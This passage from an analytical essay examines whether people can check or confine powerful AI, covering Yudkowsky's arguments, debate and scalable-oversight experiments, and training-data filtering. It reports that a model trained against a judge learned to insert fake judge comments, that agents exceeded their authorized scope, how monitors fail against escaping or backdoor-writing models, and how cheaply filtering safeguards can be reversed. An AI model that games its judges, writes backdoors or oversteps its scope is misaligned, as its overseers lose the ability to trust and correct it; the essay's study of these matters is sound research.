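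Yudkowsky proposed a working rule that if a superintelligent AI's options are more complicated than those of the provability oracle, people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they can't contain it. The figure is a precaution, and he did not derive it from any measurement.

### Why acting in the world takes so much trust

Suppose you tell an AI to win a real chess match without cheating. You can forbid bribes, drugs and tampering with the pieces, but you can't specifically forbid a trick you haven't thought of. For anything you leave out, you depend on the AI to understand what you would count as cheating and avoid it. Its judgement has to be right about every method it can find, including methods no person has considered.

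This is why Yudkowsky thought that letting an AI operate in the real world generally requires trusting it fully. An AI with judgement that reliable would be about as hard to build as one that people could safely leave unrestricted.

Many ordinary tasks don't require full trust in the AI. A warehouse robot works in the real world, but it can't do much damage and somebody can cut its power, so its owner only needs to trust it enough to risk the worst loss it could cause. The argument for full trust applies best to a powerful AI that chooses its own methods and can make mistakes nobody can undo. Most proposed pivotal acts would involve roughly this kind of AI.

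Between a game of tic-tac-toe and a pivotal act, different outputs leave different amounts of trust for people to supply:

| Output | What people can check first | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Every step | That the theorem says what they meant, and that the checker works |
| A design they can test | How it behaves in the tests | That it behaves the same way elsewhere and later |
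| Advice whose effects appear years later | Whether the reasoning seems sound | The forecast, and that the AI left nothing important out |
| Autonomous action | The AI's instructions and past record | Its judgement in situations nobody foresaw |

The bottom row is already a practical concern. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorized scope and reached other organizations' systems. The order of the rows is only a rough guide. An agent that tidies a spare copy of your files needs less trust than a design for a dam, because you can throw away the copy if something goes wrong.

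### How good a check has to be

The amount of checking people need depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that relying on an output brings a gain G if the output is good and a loss L if it is bad, and that ignoring it brings neither. If p is the chance that it is good, relying on it is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L).

If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, p must exceed 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

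Suppose that 90 per cent of an AI's outputs are good, and that people have a check that never rejects a good one. Out of 1,000 outputs, all 900 good ones pass. There have to be more than 1,000 good outputs for every bad one that passes, so the check must let through fewer than 0.9 of the 100 bad ones, which means catching over 99.1 per cent of them.

| Loss compared with gain | Chance needed that an output is good | Share of bad outputs the check must catch |
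|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None |
| 10 times | 90.9% | 10% |
| 100 times | 99.0% | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.9999% | 99.9991% |

A check that rejects some good outputs has to catch an even larger share of the bad ones. In the 1,000-times case, a check that rejected half of the good outputs would have to catch about 99.55 per cent of the bad ones.

The rule also shows why people who disagree about the danger from AI disagree about how much checking is enough. Suppose a bad output causes a catastrophe, a good one prevents it, and the catastrophe has a chance q of happening if the output isn't used. Relying on an output that has a chance p of being good leaves a risk of 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when 1 − p is less than q. Someone who puts q at 90 per cent should rely on an output with only an 11 per cent chance of being good, while someone who puts q at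 1 per cent should insist on more than 99 per cent. Yudkowsky is willing to accept an AI with nearly a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, which makes sense only because he thinks the alternative is worse.

### Selecting outputs that pass

These calculations assume that the bad outputs people meet in practice resemble the ones they used to measure the check. That assumption fails if something selects bad outputs because they pass the check.

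Suppose a check catches 99.1 per cent of bad outputs, and an AI can keep submitting different versions of a bad plan until one passes. If each version's chance of passing is independent of the others, the AI has about a 60 per cent chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 500, even if it doesn't understand the check.

An output can also be designed to pass the test. Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Even if regulators had known exactly how well their test separated clean engines from dirty ones, that figure would not have applied to these cars.

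Training an AI can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. If developers reward a system whenever a judge approves its answer, training strengthens whatever wins approval, including tricks that exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured it at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to convince a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answers were correct. They knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

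At first, training made the model more accurate. Later, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the judge had not changed. The model had learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A measurement of the judge's reliability at the start of training would have greatly overstated its reliability by the end.

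Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic that argues against each answer before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at about 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded the model for truly correct answers. More importantly, the judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic, and accuracy remained near its peak. This matters when developers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

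The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think training with debate will usually lead to such tricks unless developers restrict the players.

### Is checking easier than finding?

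Yudkowsky thinks that no check could be good enough for the outputs that matter most. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, points 28 to 30 build up to this conclusion:

- *Point 28.* The AI is more intelligent than people in the domain where they use it. It searches options they don't, so they can't think through everything it considers.
- *Point 29.* Its outputs pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before their full consequences appear. Inspecting an output therefore can't tell people whether the consequences will be good.
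- *Point 30.* If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, the AI must know something they don't, at the very least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. They then don't know enough to work out everything else those actions will do.

He concludes that no pivotal output is both checkable by people and safe to use once they have checked it. He says an AI whose plans you could fully understand beforehand would have to be much weaker than people in the relevant domain. You couldn't be sure you understood the plans of even an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool you.

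In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI's proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues from practical experience of research and development that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in nearly every field. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* tentatively attributes most of the disagreement between Christiano and a more pessimistic researcher to this belief. If people can easily check solutions, they can give AI difficult work and discard the bad results.

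Some cases strongly support Christiano. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 might take you a while, but you can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is 8,051. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a larger example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check the answer in a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) adds sudoku puzzles and websites. A team may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but you can quickly see whether the site works.

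If an AI builds you a website, you can see that it loads your photographs, but not whether a flaw in its code lets strangers read your messages. A company that hires a contractor to write software has the same difficulty. It could ask for a formal proof that the code is secure, but stating exactly what "secure" means can take as much work as writing the program.

The air conditioner shows the same split. Our eleventh-century builder couldn't understand the sketch, but he could tell that the finished machine worked by switching it on and feeling the cold air. But he would have no way to learn what a leak might do. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons from about 1930 as a safe refrigerant, nonflammable and nontoxic. Chemists realized only in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

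People are often good at checking that an output does what they asked, but much worse at checking that it does nothing else. For most products this is acceptable, because people can discover the side effects later and repair the damage. For example, chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer, which is recovering now that the world has stopped making most of them. A pivotal act is different because its hidden effects could be fatal.

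People can make checking easier by accepting only outputs they can check. If you ask for a program that always stops, and the AI gives you one so tangled that you can't tell whether it does, you can reject it and ask for a simpler one. If you want a pile of sand at least six inches high and can't tell whether the one you get is tall enough, you can ask for a taller one. You only need to be able to recognize some good outputs, not judge every possible one. But you may end up rejecting every output powerful enough to change the situation.

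Yudkowsky's general claim, that people can fully understand a plan only if the AI is weaker than they are, is false for some domains, because a person can check a factorization or a formal proof that no person could have found. But neither has the kind of real-world consequences that point 29 describes, and nobody has yet shown that any such output would be pivotal. A proof that a chip can't exceed a certain amount of computing comes closest, but its effect would depend on wide adoption.

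People can use a second AI to help them check an AI's output. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* accepts that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but argues that if a second AI points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. This idea underlies most research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are better than their supervisors.

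### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who talked through difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot or the people alone. This early result is encouraging, but the chatbot was not trying to mislead the participants, and later experiments made the task harder.

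Two arrangements are common in this research. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In a *consultancy*, a single AI argues for its answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that overseeing an AI in use often amounts to a consultancy, because a person has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Earlier experiments found that judges do worse in a consultancy than in a debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

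In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees grows. They had many language models play four games against one another, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They gave each model an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each role. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should win 1 game in 11.

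Next, they compared each model's skill in the game with its general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI under supervision were 400 points stronger in general than the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
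| Debate | A judge picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but 51.7 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing.

The estimates assume that supervision can happen in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every step must succeed. With a 90 per cent chance of success at each of five steps, the whole chain would succeed only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game, so the low figures already include the benefit of stages.

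These numbers don't measure the chance of controlling a real superintelligence, because the researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to do so, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. In Wargames, another AI narrated the story and decided who won. The differences between the games are more informative. In Debate, models with more general ability were better judges but had about the same success as debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

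In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a more specific reason why a critic helps only sometimes. They gave stronger models 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and asked weaker models to judge the answers. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5 per cent.

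Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of the five pairings, by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. One of these was the Gemini pair, so a judge can learn to reject bad solutions to puzzles it mostly can't solve. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

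The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, a good judge works through that input. Further rounds of argument did not help. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could measure both conditions before they rely on a critic.

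People also seem to benefit from debate, though they remain far from reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

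| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After a debate, participants who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of answers were that confident. By the decision rule, someone who is right 75 per cent of the time should rely on their verdict only if the possible loss is less than three times the gain. The participants were members of the public reading short exchanges. Experts with time and sources would do better, but 75 per cent is far below 99.9 per cent.

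AI judges gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more judges didn't help. When groups of identical judges discussed a case, they tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right.

Debate also works only if the judge responds to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted human verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

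In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often the judges were wrong. People won't be able to do that when an AI gives them a plan for something nobody has tried.

### A theorem about safety and trust

A mathematical result seems at first to settle the matter. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. Everything depends on how they define the three words:

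- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI that judges whether computer programs always stop. It adapts an old argument from Gödel and from Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science:

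1. Write a program, D, that runs the AI on D's own code. If the AI answers that D always stops, D goes into an endless loop. If it gives any other answer, D stops immediately.
2. If the AI answers that D stops, D runs forever and the answer is false. A safe AI therefore never gives that answer.
3. Since the AI gives some other answer, D stops.
4. People who trust the AI can follow these steps and conclude that D stops. The AI can't give that answer without making it false.

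People can therefore solve a problem that the AI can't, so by definition it isn't an AGI. This version assumes that the AI always answers and never varies its answer, but Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the theorem without those assumptions. They prove similar results for planning and for finding a path through a network. A similar limit applies under a looser definition of safety, for a system that always answers in time and gives probabilities that only have to be right to within 25 percentage points.

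The theorem is correct, but it shows much less about AI safety than the paper's title suggests. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that accurately explained how to poison a city's water would count as safe. "AGI" is defined so strictly that a system that could cure every disease and design any machine would not qualify if it answered "don't know" about D. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions might suit practical uses.

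D is also unusual because its behaviour depends on what the AI says about it. You could put a person in the same position by asking, "Will you answer no to this question?" Either answer will be wrong, though anyone watching can see whether the person said no. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs which consult an AI about themselves may not be far-fetched when AI systems have general-purpose capabilities. A second AI could judge D correctly, but someone could then write another program to defeat that AI.

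None of this prevents people from checking a particular proof, chip design or plan. The theorem applies to an AI that has to match people on every problem, and a limited AI doesn't have to. It can answer "don't know" about D and still be right about the lock on a chip.

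## Can an AI be confined to one field and still matter?

An AI that is allowed to answer "don't know" could also know very little outside its own field. Such an AI might design medicines or repair software without understanding people well enough to deceive them. To be relevant, it would have to be good enough at its subject to change the overall situation, but still poor at whatever would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that designers can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones.

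### Red cars and blue cars

Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* is that you can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method of driving a red car also works on a blue one. Yudkowsky expects the same of more important tasks, because the methods that training tends to find for problems people care about also work on problems they would rather an AI couldn't solve. Developers might teach a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

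Yudkowsky cites the human brain as part of his evidence. It has regions for vision and for coordinating movement, but none for designing cars. It did not evolve to do astrophysics, yet people can do astrophysics. Yudkowsky once debated this with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each field. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, an early language model, had a simpler design and generalized more widely than even he had argued for.

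When an AI's abilities share machinery, it is also hard to know what to remove. An AI that chooses whichever action has the best expected result has no separate part that supplies ambition, so designers could not limit its ambitions by leaving out a "drive" or "emotion", a common suggestion that Yudkowsky mentions. Designers would need to understand how a system works inside before they could tell which of its abilities can be separated.

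The car example makes his argument look stronger than it is, because paint has nothing to do with driving. A London taxi driver could handle a car in Lagos but wouldn't know the streets, and driving skill wouldn't make up for that. A limit on subject matter is more likely to hold if the dangerous ability depends on particular knowledge, like the street map, than if it depends on general skill.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) denies that even human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with programs that are fairly easy to write. The paper argues that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on a few tasks, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem that no single algorithm is best at every possible problem.

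That theorem covers problems with no pattern, whereas physics, engineering and human behaviour share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues also want AI that can quickly learn to beat people at any important task, and they don't propose confining it to one field. Such a system might specialize in one task at any given moment, but it could switch to another the next week.

### The behaviorist genie

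Yudkowsky did think one limit on subject matter, behaviorism, was worth investigating. It keeps an AI from modelling minds in detail. A behaviorist genie is a task AI with this limit, like the one that builds a brain scanner in the upload example. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* calls it one of the few open candidates for an AI that is safer because of its restriction and still capable of a pivotal act.

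The restriction has purposes besides preventing manipulation. An AI that knows little about minds, including its own, might be less able to improve itself. Yudkowsky also worried that a very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, so the AI could harm a conscious being just by modelling a person. He also wanted to stop the AI from modelling distant superintelligences, in case they influenced its decisions.

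Arbital describes two ways to build such an AI. In one, the AI may rewrite itself, but it has to notice whenever a problem becomes one about minds, and then use an approved, simple model. This is difficult because people affect so much of the world. For example, to predict how much electricity a city will use during a football final, the AI has to account for the jump in demand at half-time, when thousands of viewers put the kettle on. The designers would also need a test that reliably shows a computation is not a person, without rejecting so many harmless computations that the AI can't think.

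The alternative is an AI that runs known algorithms, never improves them, and needs people's approval before it models each new subject. Those people would never approve the manipulation of programmers as a subject. But if the AI asked to model one new subject every second, they would have 86,400 requests a day to check.

Because of this restriction, a behaviorist genie could do little to help people work out what they value or how to make other AIs safe. Arbital concedes that its designers would still have to solve most of the problem of making a task AI obedient. A commenter on the entry doubted that developers would give up so much ability for safety unless the world had already become very well coordinated. The commenter also thought that if an AI turns dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble in some other way. That is a good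 reason not to rely only on keeping an AI ignorant of people, but a developer who already had grounds to trust an AI might still want the restriction as a second layer of protection.

Today's language models are almost the opposite of a behaviorist genie. They learn mainly by predicting what people write, so they have modelled people from the beginning, and they already argue more persuasively than elite debaters.

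### Could great science come before the ability to seize power?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, offered Yudkowsky a more hopeful view in 2021. He didn't expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the time, but he hoped the first such AI would be much worse at taking over the world than at science.

Ngo also reasons from evolution. Human ancestors had to survive, find allies and compete for power in their tribes, but they never had to do particle physics, so the human brain is better suited to politics than to science. People took over the world but still haven't solved the Riemann Hypothesis. An AI trained mostly on scientific problems might develop these abilities in the opposite order.

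Suppose, for example, that an AI needs 100 points of scientific ability to carry out some pivotal task, and becomes dangerous at 100 points of ability to seize power. If its ability to seize power is always half its scientific ability, it can do the task with only 50 points of ability to seize power, and it becomes dangerous when its scientific ability reaches 200. Developers could use it safely while its scientific ability was between 100 and 200, but they would have to stop increasing it before it reached 200. Ngo agreed that his argument no longer helps once AI systems are general enough to seize power easily, even if that isn't what they do best.

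Yudkowsky accepted that Einstein's level of ability in science is probably easier to build than the same level in conquest. But he said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. He argued that when people prove theorems, they reuse ways of thinking that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another.

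He allowed one exception. If a single proof only slightly beyond human reach would save the world, a system might find it by memorizing a huge number of shallow mathematical patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, and nobody has identified such a proof.

In a later discussion, another critic argued that for any sufficiently hard task, gaining power is part of the best method. A person told to become the best chess player in the world by any means would get a copy of the strongest chess program, or the money to build a better one, instead of studying chess. Ngo replied that this describes what a highly goal-directed AI would do with almost any task. He wanted to know how goal-directed the first AI able to do a particular task would have to be, and the example doesn't show this.

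The answer probably depends on the task. One commenter compared two ways for an AI to make a billion dollars. An algorithm that is exceptional at trading shares might do it without any broader cunning. An AI that had to build a real product in a competitive industry would need to outwit rival companies, which is close to outwitting people in general. Ngo's hope is therefore most plausible for tasks without an opponent, such as designing a brain scanner, and least plausible for an operation to stop other developers.

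The theorem provers of 2026 give him some support, since they solved famous problems and, as far as anyone knows, could not have taken over the world. However, they were general language models, and their theorems were not pivotal.

### Keeping facts out of a language model

Developers can't set each of a language model's abilities separately, but they can choose its training text. If they remove a subject from that text, the model may never learn it.

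In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words).

To decide what to remove, they had another AI list key terms from 24,453 documents about biology with dangerous uses. The stricter of their two filters removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a final stage. In the looser filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored nearly half of them. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

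The researchers also had to fix their test, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

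The gap also survived deliberate tampering. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the dangerous knowledge either.

The filtered models could still use the facts they lacked when somebody supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract.

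Another technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Missing facts are therefore a weak restriction on an AI that can search the web, unless someone controls what it reads.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents made a model only as bad as an ordinary one trained with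 about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical examinations and wrote in one answer that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Its knowledge of biology suffered slightly, but its knowledge of other subjects did not.

Small scraps of text matter because models can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the French phrases quoted in them.

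### What a model can work out for itself

These results show that a model can be good at biology and hopeless at medicine, but they may be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than they seem, because medical examinations mostly test facts. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) also tested skills, and found that a model can learn much of a skill without seeing any examples of it.

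Some chess models were trained only on games in which nobody gave check. A player in check must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. When these models first encountered a check, they ranked the human player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 68 to 71 per cent.

They had not learned everything, though. In a related experiment, a model's training data included checks, but the model was never trained to predict the replies. It assigned 48 per cent of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for a normal model. It ranked the escapes well but often did not restrict itself to them.

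Marosi and Antal also derived what happens when developers remove only some of the examples. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. If f is the share of examples that remain, then for escaping check

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

where the odds are the probability of a legal escape divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in danger. Suppose a normal model has odds of 20 to 1 in some position, and a model with no examples has odds of 1 to 1. A model with 10 per cent of the examples then has odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 to 1. It prefers a legal escape 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the normal model and 50 per cent for the one with no examples.

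The second term is what the model learns from everything else it reads, and no filter for that skill can remove it. The formula also worked well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model, but other skills needed adjusted versions.

Nobody knows how far this applies to dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether they could emerge from harmless data that has passed every filter, and how that would change as models grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. This is a problem for a behaviorist genie. Developers can find most documents about virology by searching for certain terms, but people deceive, bargain and compete for power in novels, histories and the daily news, so a filter that removed all of that would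 leave very little text.

### How long a gap lasts

A missing skill also becomes easier to restore as the rest of the model improves. When Marosi and Antal gave their chess models the missing examples, the most advanced ones learned to escape check with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model would need. Including the data used to restart training, the figure was 3 to 8 per cent. General learning speed doesn't fully explain this, because the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an artificial rule of the same difficulty, which assigned each reply a scrambled label.

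The same thing happened with the programming language Rust. Researchers removed 97 per cent of the text about Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its Rust code compiled 18 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for an unfiltered model. After further training on the full text, equal to 13 per cent of its original training, it reached 37 per cent, while the unfiltered model was at 41 per cent.

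Other experiments covered different subjects and used different standards of recovery, so their figures are only roughly comparable. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viruses from the training data of models that study proteins. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at medical text, rather than only leaving medicine out.

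| Experiment | Missing subject | Largest model | Effort to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology with dangerous uses | 6.9 billion parameters | Still resistant after 300 million tokens |
| Marosi and Antal | Most text about Rust | 7 billion | 2.1% of the tokens a new model needs, to close half the gap |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | About $47 to $79 of computing |
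| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

Even the most resistant model in the table may be cheap to attack. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run like those of O'Brien and colleagues costs about $50, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The actual cost may be higher, because the models were still resistant at the end of those runs. The attacker would also need suitable text and some skill in machine learning.

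A developer could avoid most of this danger by offering the model only through a controlled service. Nobody outside the company could then retrain it, so the filtering would have to withstand only what the AI can read or work out. But the gap would exist only in that developer's model. The larger problem of AI safety involves all AI systems, and another developer could still train its own model on the full text.

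Developers can also keep a dangerous subject separate within a model instead of leaving it out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland and colleagues (2026) direct what a model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module. A company could switch a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of data filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that handles labeling mistakes better. When some biology articles had no label, they still mostly changed the part of the model set aside for biology.

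These modules come closer than filtering to letting a designer set each ability separately. Developers have not yet shown that the modules work in the largest models, or that they can isolate an ability as diffuse as skill at manipulating people.

### Biology and stronger minds

The clearest examples of AI confined to one field come from biology. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It cannot describe its programmers, because it never learned about them. According to *AGI Ruin*, people used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without a planet-sized computer. AlphaFold 2, which is not a superintelligence, ended that objection.

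Biology might help with the larger problem through either of Yudkowsky's suggestions, enhancing people's intelligence or uploading researchers, but a protein model would do only part of the work. To upload someone, engineers would have to scan a brain with tens of billions of neurons, find out which details matter, and run an accurate copy. Suppose this would take 30 years, including four years of designing proteins to label and preserve the tissue. An AI that did the protein design instantly would reduce the total to 26 years. If an AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the project takes 1 − s + s/k of the original time. Even if s were 80 per cent and k were 10, the project would take 28 per cent of the original time, or more than eight years.

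Enhancing people would also be slow if it meant changing the genes of embryos, because the children would take about 20 years to grow up, however quickly an AI had designed the changes. Yudkowsky expected rivals to catch up with the first dangerous AI within about two years. Enhancing adults would avoid the 20-year wait, but would mean safely altering brains that have already developed.

To pass the relevance test, a biological AI would have to speed up nearly every slow step, including the experiments, or humanity would have to start long before anyone could build a dangerous AI. An agreement to delay such AI might provide the time. The system would also have to work without knowledge of minds, even as it moved from proteins to brains. This would be hard, because checking whether an uploaded researcher thinks like the original requires some knowledge of thought.

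A narrow biological AI could also harm people without any goals of its own, because somebody might use it to design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues found that developers can reduce this risk with little effect on the model's ability to work with other proteins. They trained ESM-2 protein models with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as the others at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins.

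This separation is unusually clean, which is encouraging for people who want AI to study the brain without learning about pathogens. But most of the loss in performance came from one family, the retroviruses, and the model barely got worse at predicting mutations in the family that includes influenza. Anyone with the filtered model and the missing sequences could also restore its performance for about the price of a restaurant meal.

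### Computer security and early access

Computer security work is less often delayed by biological processes, and some of the most capable AI systems already do it. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, both with limits on who could use their full hacking abilities. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers has fuller access.

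These are general models, and the restriction limits only who can use them. A model that examines a company's software can also discuss its employees, write persuasive messages and plan an attack. Restricting access protects against misuse by outsiders, but it wouldn't stop the model from exceeding its authorized scope, as agents from both companies did in 2026.

It would be very hard to restrict what a cybersecurity AI can think about without making it useless. A defender looking for a flaw in a program does much the same work as an attacker, and often has to build a working attack to show that the flaw is real. Filtering out everything about attacks would probably make the AI a poor defender.

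Early access therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how quickly they repair the flaws the AI finds. Suppose an AI discovers 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining ones each week. After 12 weeks, 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, would remain. If a typical organization started with five of the flaws, chosen at random, it would still have an 81 per cent chance of having at least one left. After 26 weeks, that chance would fall to about 28 per cent.

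| Head start for defenders | Flaws still open | Chance that an organization has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 12 weeks | 28% | 81% |
| 26 weeks | 6% | 28% |
| 52 weeks | 0.4% | 2% |

The number of flaws that Mythos Preview or Astra discovered would therefore be a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. People would need to know how many flaws defenders repaired, how many organizations installed the repairs, and how long it took attackers to get an equally good model. The calculation also assumes that no new flaws appear, although programmers and AI systems write new software every day.

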